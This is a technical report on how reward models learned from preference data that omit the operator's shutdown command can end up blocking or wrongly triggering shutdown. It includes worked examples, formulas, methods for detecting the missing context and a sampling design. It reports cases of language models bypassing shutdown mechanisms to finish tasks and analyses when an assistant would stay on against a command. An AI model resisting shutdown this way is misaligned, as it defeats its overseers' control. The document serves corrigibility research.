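The lowest utility for obeying is 3 and the highest for disobeying is 2, so no improvement in the task can make up for disobedience. Within each cell, a refund still beats a return and a return beats a refusal. With a margin of 1.5, a refusal with the assistant off would score 1.5 under a shutdown command and a refund with the assistant on would score 2. An assistant with only those two options would block the shutdown. (Benavoli and colleagues later replace the margin with a lexicographic utility, which no task gain can outweigh.)

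### Taking the command away

Now remove the command from the data. The learned utility function has no input for it, so its shutdown term is a pair of fixed numbers, and Proposition 6 guarantees that at least one of the first two requirements fails for some task. Benavoli and colleagues go further and predict which one. In their account the system will learn one of the two rows in the table above, and the more common kind of example decides which:

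- If most examples favour shutdown, the system satisfies the first requirement and violates the second for every task. It switches off when the operator wants it on.
- If most examples favour staying on, the system satisfies the second requirement and violates the first for every task. It stays on when the operator wants it off.

If the data include the command but too few examples of one kind, they expect the requirements to hold for some tasks and fail for others.

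The majority claim resembles a theorem by Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad restates. Thornley considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, prevent people from pressing it, or press it itself. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what would happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent people from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably press it. Thorstad objects that the theorem concerns preferences that don't take requests into account. His dog would rather eat something off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when asked. The dog has one preference in general and another given the request, and Thorstad expects the same of agents that care about what people want.

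Proposition 6 supports his distinction, since the utility function in the table is a preference conditional on the request. But a system can learn such a preference only if the requests are in its data. Even if an operator rewarded obedience in every comparison, a fit that omits her commands will produce the kind of fixed preference that Thornley's theorem describes.

Thorstad mentions that a shutdown request could also matter as evidence that something is wrong. A system could then conclude that continuing would have bad results, even if its utility function has no term for obedience. This might help when the operator wants the assistant off because it is about to do damage that the utility function counts as damage. It would not help if she wants it off for a reason that doesn't affect the complaint, such as a software update, or if the utility function is wrong about what counts as damage.

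### How large the effect is

Benavoli and colleagues do not say how strongly the majority counts. The calculation below is not in their paper but follows from the Bradley-Terry model. Call a comparison between $[1, x]$ and $[0, x]$ a same-task comparison, because the two acts differ only in whether the assistant ends up off or on. Let $q$ be the share of same-task comparisons in which the operator had commanded a shutdown, and suppose that she always prefers the act that obeys. She then prefers switching off in a share $q$ of these comparisons.

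The task utility is the same on both sides and cancels. Write $g$ for the learned gap $s(1) - s(0)$, which is how much more utility an act gets for switching the assistant off. The best fit sets $\sigma(g) = q$, so

$$g = \ln \frac{q}{1 - q}.$$

| Share under a shutdown command ($q$) | Learned gap in favour of switching off ($g$) |
|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 |
| 40% | −0.41 |
| 60% | +0.41 |
| 90% | +2.20 |

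The gap in learned utility has the sign that the majority claim predicts, but not the size. If the system learned one of the two rows of the earlier table, the gap would be +3 or −3, the operator's full margin. Instead, the gap depends on the mix of commands. It would be the same if her margin were 3,000, because the data record how often people chose an act, not how much they cared. At $q = 50\%$ the gap is zero, so the utility function omits the operator's strongest preference.

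If the operator makes occasional mistakes, the gap shrinks. Suppose her choices under each command follow a Bradley-Terry model with a margin of 3, so that she picks the obedient act 95% of the time. Switching off then wins 59% of the comparisons at $q = 60\%$, a gap of 0.37, and 86% at $q = 90\%$, a gap of 1.83. Such mistakes never change the gap's sign, and the figures in the table are upper limits on its size.

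### A narrow majority breaks both requirements

To find out what a system with this utility function does, one has to add the task. If the assistant could handle the complaint equally well on or off, only the sign of the gap would matter. Usually it can't, since a refund may take several steps and an assistant that switches off halfway leaves them undone. Let the task gain $G$ be the task utility of the best handling available if the assistant stays on, minus that of the best handling available if it switches off. The system stays on when

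$$G > g$$

and switches off when $G < g$. The command appears nowhere in this rule. Faced with the same options, the system therefore does the same thing under both commands, which means that it obeys one and disobeys the other.

| $q$ | Learned gap | Task gain of −1 | No task gain | Task gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 | stays on | stays on | stays on |
| 40% | −0.41 | switches off | stays on | stays on |
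| 60% | +0.41 | switches off | switches off | stays on |
| 90% | +2.20 | switches off | switches off | switches off |

(A negative task gain means that the complaint goes better with the assistant off, perhaps because an experienced colleague then takes over.)

A system trained at $q = 60\%$ blocks a shutdown whenever staying on improves the task by more than 0.41, although according to the majority claim it should never do so. If the operator commands a shutdown when the assistant must stay on to complete a refund, and switching off would leave the customer with a request to return the product, the task gain is 1 and the assistant stays on. If she commands it to stay on and there is no task gain, it switches off. A narrow majority for shutdown can therefore produce a system that violates both requirements.

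The system also violates the second requirement less often than the claim implies. With a task gain of 1, it stays on when the operator wants it on, even though most of its examples favoured shutdown. It would have stayed on whatever the operator wanted, so this is not obedience.

For the first requirement to hold for every task, the gap has to exceed $d$, the largest possible task gain, so $q$ must be larger than $\sigma(d)$, the share of people who would choose the best handling over the worst if the assistant's state were the same in both. With the utilities used here, $d = 2$ and the share is 88%. A dataset needs more than 88% of its same-task comparisons under a shutdown command to rule out blocking, and fewer than 12% to rule out causing shutdown. Between these values, both requirements fail for some task.

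The range in which both fail grows as people agree more about the task. If 99% prefer the best handling to the worst, the range extends from 1% to 99%. If everyone has that preference, only the developer's penalty on large utilities keeps the fitted task difference finite. But at $q = 60\%$, the shutdown gap stays at 0.41 no matter how many comparisons the developer adds. The operator may be equally firm about refunds and shutdown, but the fit represents the first preference as very strong and the second as weak.

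### When the data mix tasks and shutdown

In the calculation above, same-task comparisons determine the gap, and comparisons between acts that leave the assistant in the same state determine the task utilities. A real dataset may also contain pairs that differ in both task and state, such as a refund with the assistant on versus a refusal with it off. If all pairs are equally common and each act has its own utility, the theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues applies, and the learned ranking follows the Borda count.

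Suppose there are $n$ ways of handling the complaint, people make no mistakes and the shutdown margin is large enough for them always to put the command first. Any act that switches the assistant off then beats any act that leaves it on in a share $q$ of comparisons. Between two acts with the same shutdown variable, the better handling always wins. Adding these up gives each act's expected number of wins if it meets every other act once. For $n = 3$ there are six acts, so each has five opponents:

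| Act | Expected wins at $q = 60\%$ | Expected wins at $q = 90\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| Off, refund | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| On, refund | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Off, return | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| On, return | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Off, refusal | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| On, refusal | 1.2 | 0.3 |

With a 60% majority for switching the assistant off, acts that leave it on and acts that switch it off alternate in the ranking. A refund with the assistant on ranks above a return with it off, even though the return won 60% of their direct comparisons. The refund ranks higher because it always beats the worse ways of handling the complaint with the assistant on. With a 90% majority, every act that switches the assistant off ranks above every act that leaves it on, as the majority claim predicts.

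In general, all the "off" acts come first only if

$$q > 1 - \frac{1}{2n}.$$

This threshold is also calculated from the theorem, not taken from a published result. It is 50% if there is only one way of doing the task, 83% for three ways, 95% for ten and 99.5% for a hundred. The majority claim is therefore exactly right when there is only one way, and it becomes less accurate as the number of ways grows. A language model can word its reply to a complaint in far more than a hundred ways, so the threshold there would be above 99.5%.

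The claim does hold for any number of tasks if the developer keeps only the majority's choice on each pair. Even a 51% majority for switching off then makes it win every pair in which the acts differ in the shutdown variable. The system never blocks a shutdown and always causes one, as Benavoli and colleagues describe.

### Where the majority comes from

Like the share of any hidden context, $q$ depends on which comparisons the developer collected, not on how often people want the system off. In the game that Benavoli and colleagues describe, the human sends her preferences with a single command, so $q$ is either 0 or 1 within each message. A mixture arises when a developer combines messages with different commands and leaves the commands out.

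Suppose, in an invented case, that a company has records of 10,000 sessions and that the operator commanded a shutdown in 100 of them. Reviewers make one same-task comparison for each session they look at, always under the command that applied in that session. They look at all 100 shutdown sessions, but the number of ordinary sessions depends on the budget:

| Ordinary sessions reviewed | $q$ | Learned gap |
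|---|---|---|
| All 9,900 | 1% | −4.60 |
| 99 | 50.3% | +0.01 |
| 10 | 91% | +2.30 |

The operator's preferences and the frequency of her commands are the same in every row. The sampling adds a constant to the gap. If $\pi$ is the share of sessions with a shutdown command, and the reviewers look at a fraction $r_1$ of those sessions and $r_0$ of the others, then

$$g = \ln \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi} + \ln \frac{r_1}{r_0}.$$

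Reviewing shutdown sessions at ten times the rate of ordinary ones raises the gap by $\ln 10$, or 2.30. Records of ordinary use are likely to favour staying on, because people rarely switch off an assistant that is working well. A safety team's dataset for studying shutdown may favour shutdown. If the two are combined, the gap depends on their relative sizes.

A system trained on a representative sample can still resist shutdown. In the first row, $q$ matches real use exactly, and the system stays on unless switching off improves the task by more than 4.60. It does what the operator wants in the 99% of sessions where she wants it on, so its average performance looks excellent. In the remaining sessions, it almost always blocks the shutdown. Ordinary preference data can produce this resistance even when no record shows a person approving of it.

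Balancing the data does not help either. With equal numbers of comparisons under each command, the gap is zero, and the assistant stays on whenever that is better for the task. Benavoli and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why such a system would avoid being switched off: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell is describing a machine whose goal does not account for shutdown. A balanced dataset without the commands produces such a goal, even though a person chose to switch the system off in half of the same-task comparisons.

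### A learner that allows for no mistakes

All of these results depend on a model in which people sometimes choose the option they like less. Benavoli and colleagues also describe a Bayesian learner that assumes people always choose the option they prefer. It starts with a probability distribution over possible utility functions, then rules out any that fail to reproduce every recorded choice by giving them a likelihood of 0. The rest get a likelihood of 1.

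No utility function fits the pooled data. A same-task choice under a shutdown command requires $u([1, x]) > u([0, x])$, and one under a command to stay on requires the reverse. Every utility function therefore has a likelihood of zero, and the learner cannot compute a result without dividing by zero. One record of each kind is enough to cause this, even in a dataset of a million records.

The same thing can happen if no pair occurs twice. Consider four choices:

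- Under a shutdown command, the operator prefers a refund with the assistant off to a refusal with it off.
- Under the same command, she prefers a refusal with the assistant off to a refund with it on.
- Under a command to stay on, she prefers a refund with the assistant on to a refusal with it on.
- Under that command, she also prefers a refusal with the assistant on to a refund with it off.

The four-cell utility function predicts each choice. Without the commands, the choices form a cycle that starts and ends at a refund with the assistant off, so no single utility scale can represent them.

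Restoring the commands to the data removes the contradictions, because each choice then constrains the utility for only one command. The noise-free learner's failure can therefore indicate missing context, although a single accidental choice by the operator would also cause it.

Allowing for mistakes makes the fit possible but hides the contradiction. Benavoli and colleagues add a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma_e$ to each act's utility, instead of the errors that lead to the Bradley-Terry formula. With $\sigma_e = 1$, the learned gap is 0.36 at $q = 60\%$ and 1.81 at $q = 90\%$, slightly smaller than before. At $q = 60\%$, the learner treats the 40% of choices that went the other way as errors by someone who can barely tell the difference between on and off, even though the operator knew exactly what she wanted each time.

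### What nobody has tested yet

Benavoli and colleagues argue for the majority claim but do not test it experimentally. Their simulations cover only deference, and the simulated assistants have no shutdown variable. The thresholds above are exact for the simple models behind them. In a large neural network, the score for switching off shares its parameters with everything else the network has learned, so both the gap and the point at which a task gain outweighs that gap could be quite different.

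Benavoli and colleagues cite tests in which some language models bypassed a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. As of 2026, no one has shown that this behaviour is linked to context missing from preference data. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes it to ambiguous instructions in the setting it examined, and Thorstad considers the evidence on shutdown resistance still very limited.

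## Detecting a missing context in an existing dataset

A developer often has only the choices in a dataset and knows little about the circumstances in which people made them. Fitting a utility function doesn't reveal that a context is missing, because a model that allows for mistakes treats contradictory choices as errors. To check for a missing context, the developer can ask people to repeat some comparisons, then split the records by any metadata, and finally fit a model that gives each option a spread of utilities. The repeats come first because they show how much random error to expect in the other two checks.

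### Repeat the comparison and look for reversals

If a person compares the same two options twice and changes her answer, something other than the options affected her choice. Some datasets contain repeats by accident. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports 683 cases where the same annotator rated two nearly identical exchanges in PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 points.

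The researchers then sorted 44 large differences between ratings of the same exchange by cause. They attributed 25 to annotators who had no real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to careless or confused rating and one to a real but unsettled opinion. They inferred these causes from the exchanges, as nobody asked the annotators for their reasons.

A developer can look for a missing context by repeating some comparisons within a session and others weeks later. Suppose a hidden fact reverses a person's preference and is present on a share $q$ of occasions. Her answers on two unrelated occasions differ with probability $2q(1-q)$, but if she answers twice within a few minutes, the fact and her answer probably stay the same. If reversals are much more common across sessions than within them, something that changes between sessions probably affects the choices, although people may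 also be consistent within a session because they remember their first answer.

Repeated judgments from the same person do not reveal a missing context that stays the same for that person, such as a student's family income, or differences in how people read the instructions. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" can both answer consistently.

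Dropping the annotators who reverse themselves most often can change a dataset's majority verdicts. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harmfulness ratings for various requests, it changed the verdict for 18.6% of the requests. The less consistent half of the annotators had rated requests as 13 points less harmful, on average, than the other half. Dropping people can also remove evidence of a missing context. For example, an operator may seem inconsistent because their shutdown commands are missing from the data.

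### What disagreement can mean

Some datasets contain several people's judgments of the same pair of answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two of them and found substantial disagreement about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They examined samples of these pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair. The length of the answers was a likely cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and errors in an answer were a likely cause in 14% and 24%, respectively.

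The request was ambiguous in about a fifth of each sample. For example, one user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server and the other displayed a command prompt. The better answer depends on what the user wanted, which is a hidden context in the ordinary sense. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement in these datasets reflects people's differing views rather than annotation mistakes.

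Anonymous choices between two options can't show which explanation is right, and Saravanan and colleagues work out exactly what remains unknown. They score a preference for the first option as +1, a preference for the second as −1 and no preference as 0, and define three quantities for each question:

- $\mu$ is the average score, which measures the overall preference.
- $\alpha$ is the share of responses that express no preference.
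- $\tau$ is the variance of people's personal average scores, which measures lasting disagreement between them.

They assume that people with no preference choose at random when the form requires an answer. The first option then wins a share $(1+\mu)/2$ of the comparisons, so the data determine $\mu$. The other two quantities can take any values that satisfy

$$0 \le \alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2.$$

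In the Pell Grant example, 80% of choices favoured the other content. This gives $\mu = 0.6$, so as many as 40% of the responses could hide the lack of a preference, and $\tau$ could be anything from 0 to 0.64. Here are four populations that would produce the same 80%, with percentages calculated for this report from the model of Saravanan and colleagues:

| Population | Two people disagree | One person reverses her answer | "No preference" answers, if allowed |
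|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the other content 80% of the time | 32% | 32% | 0% |
| 80% always pick the other content, 20% always pick the grant | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% always pick the other content, 40% have no preference and guess | 32% | 20% | 40% |
| Everyone prefers the other content 60% of the time and otherwise guesses | 32% | 32% | 40% |

Repeats distinguish the first population from the second, and a "no preference" button distinguishes it from the fourth, but neither does both. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the two together determine all three quantities. The first two percentages in each row differ by $\tau/2$, so a developer can estimate lasting disagreement from their difference.

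The two additions need very different amounts of data. Suppose a developer has one question and wants to know whether $\alpha$ and $\tau$ exceed certain thresholds, and each differs from its threshold by at least 0.2. For 95% confidence, their formulas require about 240 answers with a "no preference" button, 3,800 repeated pairs and 15,300 ordinary choices. These guarantees are conservative. In their simulations, at most 64 repeats and 64 answers with the button were enough alongside 512 ordinary choices, but they did not test the method on real annotators.

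The assumption that people with no preference guess at random also matters. If 80% of people have no preference and always pick the answer on the left, that answer wins 80% of comparisons even if the other 20% all prefer the one on the right. Showing the answers in random order makes people who always pick the left equally likely to choose either answer.

A single "no preference" button also groups people who find two options equally good with people who cannot compare them. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate buttons distinguish the two. For shutdown, a developer might need another button marked "it depends", with a space to explain on what. An operator who doesn't know which command applies is not indifferent between leaving the assistant on and switching it off, because her answer depends on the command. The extra button would let her name that missing context.

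### Split the data by recorded metadata

Records often come with a date, an annotator number, a version of the instructions or a session log. To check whether preferences depend on one of these fields, a developer fits one utility function to all the records and a separate one for each value of the field, then compares how well they predict held-out choices. In the logistic regression that Liu and colleagues describe, the developer can also let the weights vary with the field and test whether they differ.

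Suppose the canteen's diners chose soup over salad in 50 of 100 comparisons, which gives a pooled utility difference of zero. The analyst looks up the weather for each date and finds that soup won 45 of 50 comparisons on cold days and 5 of 50 on warm ones. Fitting the two groups separately gives utility differences of 2.20 on cold days and −2.20 on warm days, two strong preferences that cancelled out in the pooled data.

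A recorded field that correlates with the missing context can also reveal it. If the dataset lacks the shutdown commands but a maintenance calendar is available, sessions during maintenance probably had more commands to shut down. Suppose half of the comparisons were made under each command and the calendar identifies the command correctly in 80% of cases under either one. An operator who always prefers obedience would then choose shutdown in 80% of comparisons made during maintenance and 20% of the others, a difference that would be easy to see.

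This check can give false alarms. A developer who tests 20 irrelevant fields at the usual 5% level should expect one of them to look important by chance, so any finding needs confirmation on fresh data. The groups may also contain different questions. In HH-RLHF, the dataset that merges helpfulness and harmlessness labels, most prompts in the helpfulness part are ordinary requests, while most in the harmlessness part are attempts to provoke a harmful answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that a model trained on both parts could determine from the prompt which standard to apply, so the prompt largely made up for the labelling instruction missing from the model's input.

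### Fit a model that returns a spread of utilities

If no recorded field is related to the missing context, the choices themselves may still show which options it affects. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning for this purpose in 2023. The model learns a probability distribution of utilities for each option instead of a single utility. The spread of this distribution represents variation caused by hidden context, not uncertainty from a small sample, so it does not disappear as the dataset grows.

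In the mean-and-variance version, the model learns a mean $\hat\mu(A)$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma(A)$ for each option and assumes a normal distribution. It also assumes that the utilities of two options vary independently. The probability of choosing A over B is then

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi(m/s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $m$ is A's mean minus B's, and $s$ is the square root of the sum of the two variances. If a person chose A, the loss for that record is the negative logarithm of this probability.

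Suppose A has a mean of 2, B has a mean of 0 and both have a standard deviation of 1. The model predicts that A wins 92% of the time, and the loss is 0.08 when A wins and 2.54 when B wins. If A's standard deviation rises to 3, the prediction falls to 74% and the losses become 0.31 and 1.33. A wider spread therefore raises the loss slightly when the expected option wins and lowers it much more when that option loses.

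The categorical version does not assume a normal distribution. It uses a fixed list of utilities (ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 in the experiments) and learns how likely each is for each option. If a person chose A over B, the loss is

$$-\ln\!\Big[P(U_A > U_B) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(U_A = U_B)\Big],$$

where $U_A$ and $U_B$ are independent draws from the distributions that the model has learned for the two options. This version can represent an option that is excellent in half of the contexts and terrible in the rest, whereas a normal distribution always has a single peak in the middle.

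To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues borrow the $r^2$ measure from regression:

$$r^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[\hat\mu(A)]}{\operatorname{Var}[\hat\mu(A)] + \mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma(A)^2]}.$$

The variance and the average are taken over all options. An $r^2$ of 1 means that the options explain all the variation in utility, and a lower value means that something else contributes, which may be random error. If A beats B in 80% of comparisons and there are no other options, the mean-and-variance version gives an $r^2$ of about 0.26, whether a fifth of people firmly prefer B or everyone prefers A but chooses B by mistake a fifth of the time. A low $r^2$ is therefore a reason to look for a missing context, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

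### A test with a hidden coin flip

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial problem in which each option is a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility is the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, the utility is either twice the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin flip. The expected utility equals the number in both ranges, so option 1 is the best on average.

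The standard model's utilities closely followed the Borda count instead. The error is large in this example, because an option just below 0.8 has a Borda count of 0.90, while option 1 has 0.55, the same as option 0.45.

Distributional preference learning correctly assigned a wide spread of utilities to the options above 0.8 and a narrow spread to the rest. It could do this because option 0.9 wins half of its comparisons with option 0.1 and half of those with option 0.7, although 0.7 always beats 0.1. These results fit a wide spread of utilities for option 0.9 but no single value.

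### A test on merged helpfulness and harmlessness labels

For a more realistic test, they used HH-RLHF. Because the prompts gave away the labelling standard, they had GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human annotators 63% of the time when both used the same standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained models based on Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and obtained these values of $r^2$:

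| Training labels | Mean-and-variance | Categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Merged | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Merging the labels lowered $r^2$ in both versions, as expected if it detects hidden context. But $r^2$ was 0.53 for the merged labels in one version and for a single standard in the other, so no fixed threshold separates datasets with hidden context from those without it. The researchers could compare the merged set with its two parts because they knew what the missing context was. A developer who doesn't know can give the model one candidate field at a time as an extra input and check whether $r^2$ rises.

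They also asked whether the spread could make a utility function safer. They collected 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe and one harmful answer. A risk-averse model ranked the answers by the 1st percentile of their utility distributions instead of the mean, so an answer that was terrible under one of the standards got a low score.

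| Model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Merged | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Merged | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, risk-averse | Merged | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Merged | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Merged | 13.4% | 66.2% |

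The risk-averse categorical model preferred the harmful answer in 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model trained on the same labels, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The risk-averse mean-and-variance model preferred it in 38 pairs, which is too close to 47 to be confident of an improvement. Without risk aversion, both distributional models did worse than the standard one, so the benefit came from the cautious ranking and not from learning a distribution alone. The experiment measured only how the models scored existing answers, and nobody trained a chatbot on these scores to see whether it resisted jailbreaks.

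### What later work found

Zhang and colleagues tested the mean-and-variance version on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where the disagreement came from real annotators. They measured how often each model correctly predicted an annotator's choice and how well it identified pairs on which annotators disagreed. The detection score is the probability that the model ranks a random disputed pair as more disputed than a random undisputed one, so chance is 0.5.

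| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean-and-variance, 2023 version | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, revised | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classification of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The 2023 version detected disagreement only slightly better than chance and was much less accurate than the standard model, although its accuracy on helpfulness had matched the standard model's in the original experiments. Zhang and colleagues improved it by also training on ties and on whether a preference was slight or strong, and by letting the utilities of similar answers vary together. The best detector learned the distribution of annotators' ratings from 1 to 5, but many preference datasets don't contain such ratings.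 These results support learning a spread, but not with the original loss. Even the best detector misses many disputed pairs.

Two other papers criticise distributional preference learning for treating each option separately. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that averaging over the hidden context for each option ignores that the same annotator made many of the choices. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) reports that, in a toy problem with four groups of annotators, distributional preference learning detected the uncertainty but could not separate the groups' utility functions. The paper's own method, which infers a hidden variable behind the choices, recovered all four.

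### How visible a missing shutdown command is

None of these researchers tested their methods on shutdown, so the rest of this section applies them by calculation. Here $q$ is again the share of comparisons under a command to shut down, and $\gamma$ is the shutdown margin. For any act, the command adds either $\gamma$ or nothing to the utility, so the variance it causes is

$$\gamma^2 q(1-q).$$

This variance is largest when the two commands are equally common and close to zero when one of them is rare. The table uses the complaint example with the same margin (3) and task utilities (0, 1 and 2) as before. The $r^2$ column gives the value for a model that learned every distribution perfectly, and the last column shows how often an operator who makes no mistakes would reverse a same-task comparison on two unrelated occasions.

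| Share under a shutdown command ($q$) | Variance caused by the command | $r^2$ | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.25 | 0.23 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 18% |
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2% |

When 1% of comparisons are made under a shutdown command, $r^2$ is higher than the 0.89 that Siththaranjan and colleagues measured for helpfulness labels alone. The dataset therefore looks unusually clean, even though it doesn't record whether a shutdown command was given, which reverses the operator's preference between on and off.

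Random errors make a rare command even harder to detect. If the operator picks the obedient act 95% of the time, she reverses her choice in 9.5% of repeats when the command never changes and in 11.1% when 1% of the comparisons come from shutdown sessions. A developer who already knew the operator's error rate would still need about 2,700 repeats to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

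Metadata is more promising for a rare context. If the developer can use a maintenance calendar or a session log to identify the few shutdown sessions, the thousands of ordinary sessions no longer dilute them. With enough shutdown records, the operator's preference in that context is as clear as it would be in a balanced dataset.

Distributional preference learning has a further problem with shutdown, because the command raises or lowers the utility of many acts together. Suppose the operator always prefers a refund to a refusal when the assistant's final state is the same, and prefers the act that switches the assistant off in 60% of all other comparisons. If utilities vary independently, a refund can always beat a refusal only if the refund's lowest possible utility is above the refusal's highest. Then either a refund with the assistant on always beats a refusal with it off, or a refund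 with the assistant off always beats a refusal with it on. But the refusal wins 60% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second. No independent distributions fit these preferences, so the learned spreads could be misleading even when the command is common.

### Why risk aversion cannot replace the command

Suppose a model did learn the correct distributions. If the assistant handles the complaint equally well in either state, each act receives the margin $\gamma$ under one command and nothing extra under the other. As long as each command accounts for more than 1% of comparisons, the 1st percentile for each act falls in the case where that act disobeys the command, so the acts tie and the assistant decides by the task alone. If fewer than 1% of comparisons come from shutdown sessions, the 1st percentile excludes those sessions and the assistant stays on.

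The mean-and-variance version behaves differently but no better. Both acts have the same standard deviation, so they receive the same risk penalty and the act with the higher mean scores higher. This is the act preferred in most comparisons, and it also scored higher without risk aversion.

A developer might object that the two errors are not equally serious. Suppose that staying on against a shutdown command loses 10 units of utility, while switching off against a command to stay on loses 3. An assistant that ranks actions by their worst cases will then switch off unless staying on gains it more than 7 units from the task. If the task can never provide that much, the assistant will always switch off, even when the operator tells it to continue. Comparisons alone would not reveal the sizes of these losses either.

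Risk aversion helped with jailbreaks because a refusal is harmless under one standard and only unhelpful under the other, so a cautious model has an acceptable answer under either. But staying on and switching off are each wrong under one of the two commands, so caution can only determine which mistake the assistant risks making. The assistant needs the command to know which act would be wrong.

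## Choosing which comparisons to collect, and how many

Benavoli and colleagues warn that a dataset can record the shutdown command and still contain too few comparisons for a system to learn what does and doesn't depend on that command. They don't say which comparisons are needed, or how many. The sample sizes below are calculations from the Bradley-Terry model and standard statistics, not figures from their paper or from any study of shutdown data. They use the same invented task utilities as before (0 for a refusal, 1 for asking for the product back and 2 for a refund).

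### Six cells to fill

The developer needs three kinds of comparison under each command. Same-task comparisons show whether the operator wants the assistant on or off. In a same-state comparison, the assistant ends up in the same state whichever act she picks, so her choice shows how she wants the complaint handled. In a conflict comparison, the better way of handling the complaint disobeys her command and the worse way obeys it. Her choice shows whether the shutdown margin is larger than the task gain.

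| Command | Comparison | Example | What stays undetermined if the cell is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Same task | Refund, off, or refund, on | Whether she wants the assistant off when the task goes equally well either way |
| Shut down | Same state | Refund, off, or refusal, off | How to handle the complaint while shutting down, and whether the command changes her task preferences |
| Shut down | Conflict | Refusal, off, or refund, on | Whether a large task gain makes blocking the best act |
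| Stay on | Same task | Refund, on, or refund, off | Whether she wants the assistant on when the task goes equally well either way |
| Stay on | Same state | Refund, on, or refusal, on | The task utility in ordinary use |
| Stay on | Conflict | Refusal, on, or refund, off | Whether a large task gain makes causing shutdown the best act |

Some cells can partly replace others. Suppose that under a shutdown command the operator prefers a refusal with the assistant off to a refund with it on, and also prefers refunds to refusals when the assistant is off in both cases. She must then prefer a refund with the assistant off to a refund with it on, so the developer can infer the same-task answer. The developer can't infer the first preference from same-task answers, because an operator who would give up a shutdown to get a refund answers same-task questions the same way as one who wouldn't.

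Developers should collect same-state comparisons under a shutdown command too, because the task utility from ordinary sessions may not apply there. For example, a refund may take several steps, and an operator who wants the assistant off might prefer a quick request to return the product. Her task preferences would then depend on the command, which violates the third requirement of Benavoli and colleagues. Under that requirement, her task preferences also can't depend on the assistant's state, so the cell should include pairs with the assistant off and pairs with it on.

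Within the conflict cells, the most important comparison is between the worst handling that obeys the command and the best handling that disobeys it. If the operator picks the obedient one, then to be consistent she must pick obedience in every other conflict comparison under that command. This pair is easy to find when there are only three ways of handling a complaint. But a language model can write countless replies, and nobody knows in advance which is the best or the worst, so the developer has to search for hard cases.

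### How many different pairs

With $n$ ways of handling the complaint there are $2n$ acts, which form $n(2n-1)$ pairs under each command. Of these, $n$ are same-task pairs, $n(n-1)$ are same-state pairs and $n(n-1)/2$ are conflict pairs. In the remaining $n(n-1)/2$ pairs the better handling also obeys, so the choice is easy and reveals little. For $n = 100$, only 100 of the 19,900 pairs (0.5%) are same-task pairs, so a developer who pairs acts at random will collect few of them.

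The comparisons only need to connect the options, as *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) confirms, so for 200 acts, 199 well-chosen pairs out of the 19,900 are enough. Random pairs are less efficient. According to *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025), a random design for $n$ options can leave them in unconnected groups if it includes each pair with a probability below about $\ln n / n$. For 200 acts, this threshold is 2.6%, or roughly 530 pairs under each command.

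Assumptions about the form of the utility reduce the number further. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility* (2026) points out that a utility computed from features can be determined even when the comparisons leave some options unconnected, because all options share the same parameters. If the utility is a shutdown term plus a task utility that is the same under both commands, there are 101 unknown differences instead of 398 for a hundred ways of handling the complaint. Comparisons from ordinary sessions then determine the task utility for shutdown sessions too. The developer still needs some same-state comparisons under a shutdown command to check that the operator's task preferences are the same.

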